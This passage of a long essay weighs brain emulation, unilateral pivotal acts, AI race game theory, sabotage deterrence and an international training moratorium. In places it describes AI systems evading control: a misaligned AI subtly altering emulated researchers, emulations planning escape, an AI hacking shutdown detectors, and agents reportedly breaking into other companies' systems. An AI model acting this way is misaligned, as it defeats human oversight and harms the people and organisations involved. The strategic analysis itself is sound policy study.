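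### Would an emulation have the right values?

Emulations are also attractive because they start with a person's values, so nobody has to teach them any. The 2025 post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* treats this as proof that alignment is possible. A faster copy of a woman would be more capable than she is and could still want what she wants. The post predicts that a typical emulation would care about its original at least a little, enough to keep her alive if it ever became all-powerful. For some people, the match in values could be nearly perfect.

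The post also defends a bolder claim, *upload necessity*. The weak form is that it's very hard to build an AI that is smarter than a typical person and aligned with her unless it contains an emulation of her, whether or not its builders intended that. The strong form is that a perfectly aligned successor has to be an emulation. The author thinks there is "a decent chance" that the strong form is true of nearly all humans.

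The argument starts with an AI that learns what a woman wants by observing her. It can ignore details such as how she bends her wrist when she flosses, but it must predict her wishes in a huge variety of situations, many of them new. As its model of her improves, the model increasingly resembles her mind, until it amounts to an emulation. The author adds that people's values refer to the people who hold them. For example, the author wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, and wouldn't be satisfied if someone else solved them. If a person's values are about as complicated as her mind, running her mind may be the only way to find out exactly what she values.

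Altruists, parents and friends seem to be counterexamples, because they care about people they haven't copied. The author replies that parents partly shape their children's values to match their own, and that close friends model each other in detail. A completely selfless altruist might be a real exception.

One commenter objects that the claim rests on a disputed view about ethics. If there's no correct way to turn a person's muddle of emotions, intuitions and conflicting wishes into consistent preferences, each person has to work it out, and running that person's mind may be the only way to get the answer. But if there is a correct way, an AI might learn it, while some people's emulations might be too bad at philosophy to find it or might not care to look. Those emulations couldn't be perfectly aligned successors to the people they were made from. The author answers that only some of the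 emulated people need to succeed, and that they would have plenty of time once the acute risk period was over.

A pivotal act does not require either form of upload necessity to be true. The strong form is about perfect alignment, but an AI that helps governments monitor chips could do this well without predicting what anyone would want in ten thousand years. The claim matters more to people who hope a superintelligence will eventually run the world according to human values.

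The plan with fifty researchers also depends on them staying on the side of everyone who isn't emulated. An emulation devoted to its original may not care about anybody else. *3. Uploading*, part of a series of essays on AI and ethics, points out that emulated people aren't aligned with humans or with each other, because humans aren't aligned with other humans. A commenter on the 2025 post described meeting a chief executive who was charming and almost completely amoral, and a faithful copy of him would have the same character.

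The author would therefore emulate more than ten people, so that the decent ones can band together and enforce norms, as people do now. This should work as long as no one gets a large lead over the others in speed or number of copies. The plan doesn't specify who would choose the first group, but the author suggests choosing people who are good at philosophy. The commenter who raised the problem about ethics replied that such a group would contain far too many atheists to represent humanity, and that many people would oppose the plan for that reason.

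### Who would build the emulations?

If people need an AI's help to build emulations, they must already have an AI they can trust. Yudkowsky's example makes this easier by restricting the AI. It can build molecular machines, but its makers have kept it from modelling human minds in any detail, which should make it much worse at manipulating people. They tell it to build a device that scans human brains and emulates them at high speed with as little error as possible, and it does this without simulating any whole human brains as tests.

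The AI then supplies a machine, and humans do the thinking about alignment. That's safer in one way than asking the AI for a theory of alignment, because the researchers' friends could talk to the emulations and compare them with the people they knew. But the restriction also makes the job harder, because an AI that can't model a human mind can't easily check whether its device preserves one. The first researchers emulated would therefore also be the first human test subjects. A misaligned AI might also build a device that changed them slightly in its favour, and their friends might not notice.

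The 2025 post proposes making an emulation without a superintelligent inventor. Developers would train a program to predict what one person will do, until it thinks as she does. Yudkowsky objects that predicting a person is harder than being her. A program can act like her by producing one plausible action, but to predict her well it has to judge how likely every possible action is. Training might therefore produce something smarter than she is that imitates her very well but has its own goals.

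The author accepts this argument but proposes a way around it. If the available data fully determine what the person does next, predicting her is no harder than simulating her. So the developers would give the program recordings of her brain activity that at first run right up to each action, then stop earlier and earlier before it. To keep predicting correctly, the program would have to learn how her brain gets from one state to the next. The author also insists on training the program from scratch rather than starting with an existing large model, so that if it failed to emulate her, it probably wouldn't be much smarter than she is.

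A commenter doubts that this would work, because machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike their training, and a person who has lived through centuries at high speed would certainly be in one. The author is more optimistic, but admits that the program must learn to predict only the person and not the world around her, which would require training it in a very carefully constructed environment.

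Even if the method worked, an emulation would probably need much more computing power than an ordinary AI of the same ability. The author thinks emulated researchers running perhaps 100 times faster could make alignment much easier if people can pause the more dangerous kinds of AI research. Without a pause, the emulated people would have to improve themselves fast enough to keep up with AI, which the author thinks would be very hard.

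### What if brain research leads to AI first?

Nick Bostrom worries that people who try to emulate a brain may instead build something else, such as *neuromorphic AI*, which copies some features of the brain but isn't accurate enough to be an emulation. He describes this kind of AI in a passage from his book *Superintelligence* that the online index *brain emulation* reproduces. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, he predicts that emulation research would probably produce neuromorphic AI first. After that it might produce a distorted, roughly human mind, and only later a faithful copy of a particular person's mind.

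Neuromorphic AI could have much of the brain's ability to learn without any person's values. Emulation research most lacks an understanding of how brains learn, which is probably also what AI developers would most like to take from it. But companies are already building powerful AI without detailed maps of the brain, so brain research may not add much to the danger today, though it could add a lot during a pause that stopped the usual methods of building AI but not brain research.

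Even if researchers avoid this and succeed in emulating people, someone may later build a more powerful AI. Bostrom calls this step the *second transition*. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon likewise describes emulation as "not a stable resting point", though she thinks it may help people build safe AI.

*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book, gives several reasons why developing emulation before AI might be safer than going straight to AI. Emulated people would already be numerous and fast, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them and might be easier for them to control. The group that developed emulation first might also have a long enough lead to build AI without rushing.

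But humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. If building AI directly carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, while emulation carries a 20% risk and AI built after it carries 30%, then emulation raises the chance of survival from 50% to 56%. If emulation also carries a 30% risk, the chance of survival is 49%, slightly worse than building AI directly. Bostrom thinks emulation probably reduces the risk from the first transition, but he finds the overall effect unclear. He thinks people who doubt that ordinary humans can learn to control AI have more reason to promote emulation.

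The objection is weaker against Yudkowsky's plan than against a world full of emulated workers, because the fifty would be working on a safe second transition from the start. In the wider world, a company that used only faithful emulations might lose to one that built stranger and more capable minds. When a commenter raised this, the 2025 post's writer suggested regulating the second company out of existence, finding safe ways for emulations to improve themselves, or having a small team of early emulations perform a pivotal act. The last suggestion assumes that the team will think of an act nobody has found yet, which may be reasonable if it has centuries to look.

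### What happens once people can copy minds?

If anyone can copy an emulated worker cheaply, employers will prefer the copies that help them most. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that this would favour *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy that doesn't mind its owner deleting it after an hour's work is cheaper to employ than one that demands a long life. Suppose that only 1% of emulations are this willing at first, but that the ratio of them to the rest doubles every month. After ten months they make up 91% of all emulations, even though no individual has changed its mind.

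Shulman thinks superorganisms could be more likely to override human values, because they would be capable and very well coordinated. They could also help the world solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about a future society of emulations, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He sees the paper as extra support for Yudkowsky's expectation that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world, which Hanson has long disputed.

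This kind of selection requires copying and competition, so it needn't affect fifty researchers whom nobody copies. It becomes a problem if the technology spreads or someone steals a researcher. A thief could make thousands of copies and force them to work. The 2025 post admits that torture could probably turn almost any emulation against its original. The theft would also end the team's advantage, since the thief would have the same minds and perhaps more computers.

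Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favour developing emulation openly, but argue that the safest policy depends on how well people can protect the computers involved. Openness seems to make emulation safer if the computers can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if they can't. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems during a test, so it would be rash to assume that a computer holding fifty of the most valuable minds in the world would stay secure.

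The owner of the computer might be as dangerous as a thief. One commenter on the 2025 post fears that people will run private servers full of emulations and abuse them without anyone noticing. The commenter doesn't expect governments to defend emulations for long, because emulations, unlike citizens, can't rise up against a government that ignores them. The author replied that people would put a lot of work into a plan once emulation looked practical, and that the earliest emulated people could shape the rules. They can do so only if whoever controls the servers lets them.

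### Would they still be the same people?

A friend who visited the fifty researchers once a day would find them 27 years older each time. After one calendar year they would have lived for 10,000 years, about twice as long as recorded history, with only each other for company. Nobody knows what this would do to a human mind. The 2025 post acknowledges that someone could drive an emulation insane by running it 10,000 times faster than everything else, but says competent planners would avoid this. Yudkowsky's example uses that speed, although his researchers would at least have one another.

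Emulated researchers could also stay sane but come to want different things. The author expects an emulation to drift from its original unless it keeps studying her, and thinks even a near-perfect match would probably decay over time. The author isn't very worried, because people usually approve of how their values have changed. A commenter replied that this is mostly a tautology, since people judge their old values by their new ones. He added that a version of himself after hundreds of years of drift might horrify him.

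The commenter is right that approval afterwards proves little. Safety depends on whether the people outside would still trust the researchers, and those people will have had only a few days to notice any change.

The simplest remedy is to keep each life short. Each researcher could work for thirty subjective years, then hand over to a fresh copy made from the original scan, who would spend the first five years reading the notes. The team would lose only a sixth of its working time, and nobody would be more than thirty years removed from the person the world agreed to trust. But each career would last about 26 hours of calendar time, so the project would have to delete or store more than 16,000 people a year.

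### What would people owe them?

If emulated people are conscious, deleting them might amount to killing them. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that creates an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma begins confused and becomes coherent only after the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error. The company then tests her repeatedly by making her think she has escaped, and alters her mind whenever she chooses badly. Because she does much worse after a hundred subjective years, it also keeps resetting her to earlier states.

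Bradley and Saad argue that the company plausibly wrongs Emma in ten ways. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many copies of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, spies on her, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. Many of these wrongs come from ordinary safety measures, so Bradley and Saad argue that it is hard to make an emulation safe and also treat it well. They don't predict that companies will treat emulations the way this one treats Emma.

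The company might say that Emma's life is good overall, or that it could make up for the harm by giving her a lot of pleasure. Bradley and Saad reply that giving someone pleasure doesn't cancel a wrong done to them, and that a happy life for a later copy does nothing for the copies the company deleted. The company might also say that a less scrupulous rival would have got there first. But if every company reasons like this, together they create the race that each uses to justify itself.

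Fifty willing researchers would have much less to complain about, because they would remember agreeing to the project and would share its aim. They would arrive with adult values, so nobody would need to brainwash them or keep them confused for millions of years. But an emulation might change its mind after a decade, and its original's promise would be a poor reason to keep it in the project. Anyone worried about theft or drift would also want to confine and monitor the researchers, and both confinement and monitoring are on the list of wrongs.

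Storing retired copies seems kinder than deleting them, but Bradley and Saad ask what would ensure that nobody destroys the backups. The project could promise to wake all of them once the world is safe. Keeping that promise would take a lot of resources, since there would be over 16,000 more people to wake every year, but perhaps preventing human extinction would justify it.

The moral problems would begin before anyone emulated a human, since researchers would emulate animals first. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers the moral status of animal emulations uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. If that's right, an emulated mouse in pain deserves much the same concern as a living one, and many failed attempts could cause much suffering.

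Treating emulated researchers well would also make the plan safer. One reason the 2025 post gives for trusting emulations is that its author wouldn't exploit one. It adds that an emulation might try to escape if the person it was copied from forced it to work constantly for nothing. Fifty emulations who think 10,000 times faster than their guards would have plenty of time to plan an escape.

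## Does planning a pivotal act by one actor add to the danger?

Rival labs that learn of a plan to stop them may behave much worse than in the examples so far, where they carry on as before until somebody stops them. For this reason, Critch argued in 2022 that it's dangerous for an AI company even to intend a pivotal act that forcibly shuts down everyone else's AGI projects. He counts an act as forcible if it violates other people's property or threatens to, even if nobody gets hurt.

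### Harm before anyone acts

Critch thinks the trouble would start with hiring, because a company planning a pivotal act needs employees who will at least tolerate a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world. Such people would find it hard to cooperate with other organisations in good faith. As the company grew, employees would also trust each other less, because any colleague might turn against the plan or leave for a competitor. If they eventually controlled a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them, leaving little time to check whether it was aligned.

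Employees who leave will tell others about the plan. Rival companies will then learn that if they come second, they will lose all control over the future and may face an attack on their property. Critch expects this to make them desperate, so that they take more risks and put less effort into safety.

Critch accepts most of the usual case for a pivotal act, including that AGI could cause human extinction and that one safe AGI wouldn't keep other projects from eventually building an unsafe one. But he doesn't accept that the first developers should therefore use their AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has AGI, and it can show them to influential outsiders who hadn't believed such things were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI. Critch still wants emergency shutdown devices like the emitters in his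 "AI immune system", but he doesn't want AI companies to plan them.

Much of the danger depends on whether rivals find out about the plan. One commenter, who has built hardware and software systems, thinks they would. In that person's projects, coming up with a solution was probably less than 1% of the work. An AI that invented remarkable machines would still need people to build factories, order parts and fix mistakes, perhaps for years, and competitors would wonder what the factories were for. Secrecy would be easier if the AI needed only existing computers, though employees could still reveal the plan.

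### Would governments be any easier to persuade?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that governments haven't even banned gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous, despite plenty of proposed rules and frightening demonstrations by scientists. He argued that a ban on dangerous AI should be harder still, because the worst problems with AI are harder to notice than a plague and there is far more money in AI. Wentworth thinks that aiming to act alone makes a successful pivotal act several orders of magnitude more likely, even allowing for how others would react.

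Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act without the intentions that have to come before it, and that nobody can assemble a project capable of such an act without frightening other labs. Wentworth replied that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone but hadn't compared them with the problems of getting all the major governments to act together.

Wentworth is right to ask for a comparison, but it has to include the cases in which nobody completes a pivotal act. Suppose a plan to act alone has a 10% chance of success, and a plan to work through governments has a 0.1% chance. Suppose also that humanity has some chance of surviving if the plan fails, and that the fear and racing caused by a plan to act alone halve this chance. If the chance would otherwise be 5%, acting alone gives humanity about a 12% chance of survival, and working through governments gives about 5%. If it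 would otherwise be 50%, acting alone gives about 33%, and working through governments gives about 50%. So even if Wentworth is correct about which plan is more likely to succeed, acting alone is better only if humanity's prospects are otherwise very poor, as he and Yudkowsky think they are.

As a compromise, another commenter suggested that people shouldn't found companies to carry out pivotal acts, but that well-meaning developers who happen to be able to carry one out should consider it. Their ability to do so would suggest that other developers will soon have it too, and that regulation has failed to stop them. The commenter didn't expect this to encourage racing, since well-meaning developers should be equally happy for any other well-meaning developer to act first.

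That would work better if developers agreed about who is well-meaning. If they don't, a widely known rule of this kind gives every lab a reason to fear whichever lab is ahead. The rule also leaves each lab to judge whether its own AI is aligned. The commenter asked whether there's reason to expect labs to be systematically biased about this. Even if they aren't, the first lab to make a mistake could act on it. If each of five labs has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its AI is safe enough, there's a 41% chance that at least one of them does.

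### A race that neither side wants

The forum post *Claim*, on how credible plans for a pivotal act may drive an AI race, describes a game between two equally capable developers. Each chooses whether to race or hold back. Racing carries a risk *p* of existential catastrophe. If they avoid catastrophe, the first developer to build an aligned AI immediately takes control of all other AI development.

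Suppose each developer values a catastrophe at −1, no race at 0, winning at 0.5 and its rival winning at 0. The risk of catastrophe is the same whether one developer races or both do, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. The table shows each developer's expected payoff.

| | Expected value | *p* = 30% | *p* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the rival races | −*p* | −0.3 | −0.4 |
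| Only this developer races | 0.5(1 − *p*) − *p* | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| Both race | 0.25(1 − *p*) − *p* | −0.125 | −0.25 |

At a 30% risk, a developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 0.05 instead of 0. If the rival races, joining in is worth −0.125 instead of −0.3, because the danger is there anyway and racing gives the developer a chance of winning. The developers are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race although both would prefer that neither did.

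At a 40% risk, racing alone is no longer worthwhile, so neither developer has a reason to start if both are holding back. This mutual restraint is stable at any risk above one in three. But if both are already racing, neither has a reason to stop, since −0.25 is still better than −0.4. At this risk, a developer should hold back if it thinks there's less than a 40% chance that its rival will race. The post claims that mutual restraint can't survive even a small chance of a mistake, but this seems to be an error. The post says that software did the algebra and that nobody checked the results carefully.

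In this game a second racer adds no risk because the winner stops the loser in time, as a pivotal act is supposed to do. If the winner can't stop the loser, each racer may add its own independent risk of *p*, and two racers at 30% each would then produce a total risk of 51%. The next table compares the stable outcomes and the total risk, using the same values for winning and losing as before.

| Risk per racer | The winner can stop the loser | The winner can't stop the loser |
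|---|---|---|
| 15% | Both race (15%) | Both race (28%) |
| 30% | Both race (30%) | One races, the other holds back (30%) |
| 40% | Both race (40%) or neither does (0%) | Neither races (0%) |

A credible plan for a pivotal act therefore makes the world safer if the risk is low enough that both developers would race anyway. At a risk of 30%, it makes no difference as long as the developers can settle which of them holds back. At 40% it can only do harm, because without the plan neither developer would race. This is a problem for people who want a pivotal act because they think building AGI is very dangerous. The developers in the game know the risk, though. Real developers may badly underestimate it and race regardless, in which case someone who can stop the loser may still save everyone.

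The fear that Critch worries about makes racing more attractive. So far, a rival's victory has been worth 0, the same as no race. Suppose instead that each developer expects its rival to treat it badly and values the rival's victory at −0.5. At a 40% risk, if the winner can stop the loser, a developer should now hold back only if it thinks its rival is less than 25% likely to race. Even if the winner can't stop the loser, it's again stable for both to race, because that's worth −0.64 to each developer, while holding back alone is worth −0.7.

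RAND, an American research organisation, found something similar for competing countries. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one of two countries is certain to build AGI, and that each can hurry by putting less effort into reducing the risk. Both are likely to hurry if being first is worth more than the extra risk they perceive. If it's worth less, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable. A pivotal act makes being first worth as much as it can be. *Information Hazards in AI Races* also finds that, under most assumptions, a race is at least as dangerous when a small lead is more decisive.

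Real developers can also change their minds during a race. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each decide when to stop permanently. The risk of disaster continues until both have stopped. If each firm knows the other is rational and immediately sees when it stops, the race goes only a limited distance. But if each suspects that the other will never be willing to stop, the result depends on how much they trust each other. With little trust, every equilibrium of a simplified version of the model ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms might stop at once or race to disaster, and with a lot of trust, they will very probably stop.

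A company that plans to keep going until it can shut down everyone else looks very much like a firm that will never stop, so a cautious rival may be less willing to stop for it than for any other kind of company. The model doesn't let either firm force the other to stop, so it can't show how often a pivotal act would succeed. But the trust it describes matters in practice. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

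### Would rival states let it happen?

If a project seeks dominance, governments might try to stop it before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects. They called this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a similar situation may arise by default. The threat of sabotage alone might be enough to make countries avoid provocative AI projects.

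A company with excellent intentions and a perfectly aligned AI could still provoke another country to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state would fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival could control it. Losing control would put everyone in danger, while a rival that kept control might be able to defeat nuclear deterrence and dominate every other country. They don't expect Russia, for example, to be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

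Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat would work. He doesn't think the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country without nuclear weapons. Neither would know exactly when to attack, since there's no obvious point at which AI development becomes intolerable. A country that expects an attack also has a reason to hurry, because a superintelligence might be able to prevent the attack. Mazarr fears both sides would watch each other with near-paranoia and start a war by mistake. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, also worries that states can't see each other's progress well enough.

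Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM. They would draw the line at fully automated AI research, in which AIs design their successors with little human oversight. They say that, by most forecasts, states would have months or years between that point and superintelligence. They also think deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

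This is a good reply to the demand for an exact threshold, but it doesn't fully answer the problem of haste. If a developer believes the last few months will decide everything, a warning that others will attack during those months gives it a reason to finish sooner or work in secret. Either would make it harder to check whether the AI is aligned.

Losing the project may also not be enough of a punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a RAND critique, which Mazarr co-wrote, as saying that a country loses its program whether it halts voluntarily or is attacked. In the game, a lone racer expects to gain 0.05 at a 30% risk. If a rival has a 50% chance of ending the project early, and the developer then ends up no worse off than if it had held back, the expected gain falls to 0.025. The threat fails because racing is still better than holding back. It works only if sabotage leaves the developer more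 than 0.05 worse off than holding back would, through wasted investment, for example, or a wider conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats are useful even if they don't stop a determined country, because the country must devote resources to protecting itself and its defiance reveals its intentions to others.

Rivals have a stronger motive for sabotage if one country could pull ahead suddenly. Wildeford questions the framework in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja report that he and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage, since China and the United States are probably only months apart in AI. But Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn even a short lead into an enormous one. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so there would be no single moment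 when one country could gain total dominance. If he's right, rivals have less reason to attack, but one actor would also find it much harder to carry out a pivotal act.

Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and wants those projects and the rest of society to be better able to survive an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. This disagreement matters for pivotal acts because resilience gives rivals less reason to attack, but also makes it harder to stop a project that really is about to seize control.

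### An attempt that is only half strong enough

Even if nobody interferes beforehand, a pivotal act could fail in a way that leaves the world worse off. A commenter on Critch's argument says that if a company destroyed everyone's GPUs, every government would regard it as an enemy. Unless the company could defend itself against all of them, they would destroy it, rebuild the chip factories and carry on, trusting each other much less than before. The commenter concludes that the company needs an AI that can defeat every country's military, and probably has to become a world government or take one over. An AI that could do all this safely might be almost as hard to build as a fully aligned one.

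The gentler pivotal acts on Yudkowsky's list don't have to anger governments, and neither does one that governments have asked for. But an act that stops every other AI project against its owner's wishes is likely to anger some governments with nuclear weapons, and they might respond before they know how much the attacker can do. The most dangerous attempts are probably those of intermediate strength, since a far weaker one may do little damage and an overwhelmingly strong one may end before anyone can respond. A developer with an untested AI would find it hard to know beforehand which kind it was about to make.

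Russell's proposal for a nuclear monopoly raised the same problem, because it relied on any war to enforce it being short. Einstein was much more pessimistic. Convergence Analysis recounts that he pointed out that no military leader had suggested the United States could make the Soviet Union surrender without a major ground invasion of Europe and Asia. He thought that even the easiest victory would leave Western Europe in ruins, and that the winners would have to rebuild it and police the Soviet Union for generations.

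Einstein argued that the American nuclear monopoly wasn't enough for the United States to impose its will on the world without intolerable losses. A lab with the best AI could be in a similar position. His objection is weaker against an actor with an overwhelming advantage, because a superintelligence might win without an invasion. But a monopoly on AI could be shorter than the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years, because a rival that steals a trained model can run it without repeating the work of building it.

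The history of the bomb also supports Critch's point about fear. Convergence Analysis quotes Otto Frisch, a Manhattan Project physicist, on why scientists began work on such a terrible weapon. They were at war, and he thought some German scientists had very probably had the same idea. Germany never came close to building a bomb, but suspecting that it had a plan was enough to make Frisch and his colleagues start work. Similarly, an AI company that has never mentioned pivotal acts may frighten its rivals simply by being ahead. Critch was relieved in 2022 that the leading labs didn't seem to share the pivotal act philosophy. But Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", which a worried government could easily read as a plan for dominance.

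### Would the winners give up their power?

A group that succeeds in carrying out a pivotal act will still have whatever allowed it to overrule everyone else. Researchers at Forethought warned in 2025 that advanced AI could let a few people seize power, because AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup normally needs. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, but an AI aligned with the group would do what the group wanted.

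The group might sincerely intend to hold power only until researchers have solved alignment. But it would also decide when they had solved it, and it could always find reasons to wait longer. Its members might quarrel or die, and their successors might have other aims. At worst, the group or its successors could rule badly for ever.

Russell's plan had the same weakness. The United States was eventually supposed to hand over its own bombs to the international authority, but by then it would have disarmed everyone outside its alliance, and nobody could have forced it to.

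Even a sincere promise to give up power is therefore hard to believe, and rivals who don't believe it have the strongest reason to race or attack. The group could make its promise more credible by giving up some control in advance. For example, it could let several governments inspect the AI and require all of them to agree before anyone used it against another project. This would slow the group down, and one government could block an act that the world urgently needed. The group would also no longer be acting alone, so its plan would be closer to a pivotal process.

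## Could many institutions bring about the change together?

Governments could each carry out part of the change themselves, rather than only approve one group's plan. For example, different states and companies could each build part of Critch's "AI immune system", which would use emitters to shut down rogue AI. Critch argues in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that this would be safer than one lab doing everything, because it wouldn't change the whole world at once. He doesn't predict that it would succeed, but he thinks it would also be easier, because it would avoid the hiring problems and fear among rivals that he expects from a plan to act alone.

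Piecemeal change is less likely to cause a disaster, but it leaves more time for someone else to cause one. Partial protection may also be worth little. If the emitters covered 95% of the world's data centres, a rogue AI could still run in the other 5%.

### Who would watch the computers?

Yudkowsky thinks the immune system sounds mild only because it's vague, and in his reply to Critch he asked whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed it. The question is a little unfair, since Critch had set the details aside on purpose, but those details determine whether many governments would ever agree to it.

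Other commenters added details that mostly made the plan look worse. One thought that non-nuclear pulse weapons still rely on explosives, so an emitter would be something like a missile. If the system detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, it might have to fire into that country. False alarms would be very dangerous. A system that checked a billion computers every day and wrongly flagged only one in a billion would fire at an innocent owner about once a day.

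The same commenter argued that engineers can already make some devices effectively impossible to hack. Such a device runs code that nobody can change, has very few outside connections, and uses several computers that check each other. An emitter could perhaps work like this, but a detector would be much harder to protect. Another commenter pointed out that a detector would have to process huge amounts of data from unsafe computers and receive frequent updates, so it would be a large, complex program that a clever AI could probably hack. The AI would only have to delay the alarm until it had moved out of the emitters' range.

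Yudkowsky's reply therefore succeeds against the immune system as Critch describes it, but it's weaker against pivotal processes in general. Tax collectors also rely on force in the end, and most people accept this because the rules are public and they have some say in them. Still, anyone who proposes a pivotal process should explain who does the monitoring and what happens to a country that refuses.

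### An international moratorium

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants humanity to stop before it builds general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds human experts. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, quoted by Convergence Analysis, he argues that weaker, more transparent AI could provide nearly all the benefits people really want. If some benefits turn out to need superhuman AI, people can build it later, once they judge it safe. But if they build it now, they are very unlikely to be able to go back.

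*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, works out much of what this would take. They think the agreement has to cover the whole world. If the United States stopped alone, they expect a Chinese company to catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

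The draft limits AI training by the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The table shows its two main thresholds, and a run a hundred times larger than the higher one. It assumes that 16 H100 chips cost $500,000, as in the draft, and that they run at half their maximum speed of 989 trillion operations a second. (AI training can use less precise arithmetic than the brain emulation estimates assumed, so the same chip is much faster here.)

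| Operations | Rule under the draft | H100s needed to finish in six months | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval and monitoring start here | 1 or 2 | About $50,000 |
| 10²⁴ | The ban starts here | 130 | $4 million |
| 10²⁶ | Banned | 13,000 | $400 million |

Nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous AI, so Scher and colleagues set the ban's threshold slightly below the size of some leading models of 2025, which they didn't expect to be dangerous. This margin is useful because a cheat could fairly easily hide 130 chips, but hiding 13,000 would be much harder.

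Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to a site it declared. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored run in writing, and would check that it used only methods from an approved list. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by tracking sales, measuring power consumption and encouraging whistleblowers.

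Limits on chips would gradually stop working if people kept finding better ways to train AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in about four years, which is few enough that nobody would need approval to train it. After ten years, a single H100 chip could train it in under ten hours.

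The draft would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI more capable. If this cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.2-fold, such a model would escape monitoring after 25 years instead of four. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the restriction partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research.

AI progress has made the 2025 draft less adequate. It mostly restricts training and lets people keep running existing AIs. Scher and colleagues warned that this wouldn't be enough once someone had trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development work, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face. These facts don't show that existing AIs could cause an existential catastrophe, but a treaty written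 now would probably also have to restrict how people run the most capable ones.

Countries would first enforce the moratorium through diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could use other means to disrupt the forbidden project. Yudkowsky was blunter in an essay for *Time*, writing that countries should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". So a moratorium is a pivotal process in Critch's sense, but it might still involve an act of war.

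Countries might also have to respond quickly to cheating. If a government with 100,000 H100 chips expelled the inspectors, it could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over three weeks. Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of all AI chips and the industry that makes them, after which a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided to keep the chips for safe uses, and are optimistic that good verification and political will would be enough.

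Either the United States or China could also block action under the agreement, because the coalition's council would act only by consensus and either country could veto the decisions of its technical body. If one of them cheated, the other couldn't rely on the coalition to punish it. The draft partly accounts for this by letting both countries use their own intelligence services to check compliance.

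Governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the current path is worse, because a private company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a good reason to prefer the moratorium to a race, but the monitoring could still do harm, and it would give a government that already spies on its citizens a new excuse for doing so.

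By itself, a moratorium only delays the danger. Scher and colleagues would lift it once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that the researchers' methods worked, and the world could monitor a single cautious project. The agreement has to last until then. If alignment takes 30 years, an agreement with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has a 55% chance of lasting that long. With a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 21% chance.

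### Nuclear control after 1945

Scientists and governments tried and failed to bring nuclear weapons under international control. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate before an arms race began. According to Convergence Analysis, he interested President Roosevelt in the idea, but a meeting with Winston Churchill went disastrously, Roosevelt deferred to Churchill, and the idea came to nothing.

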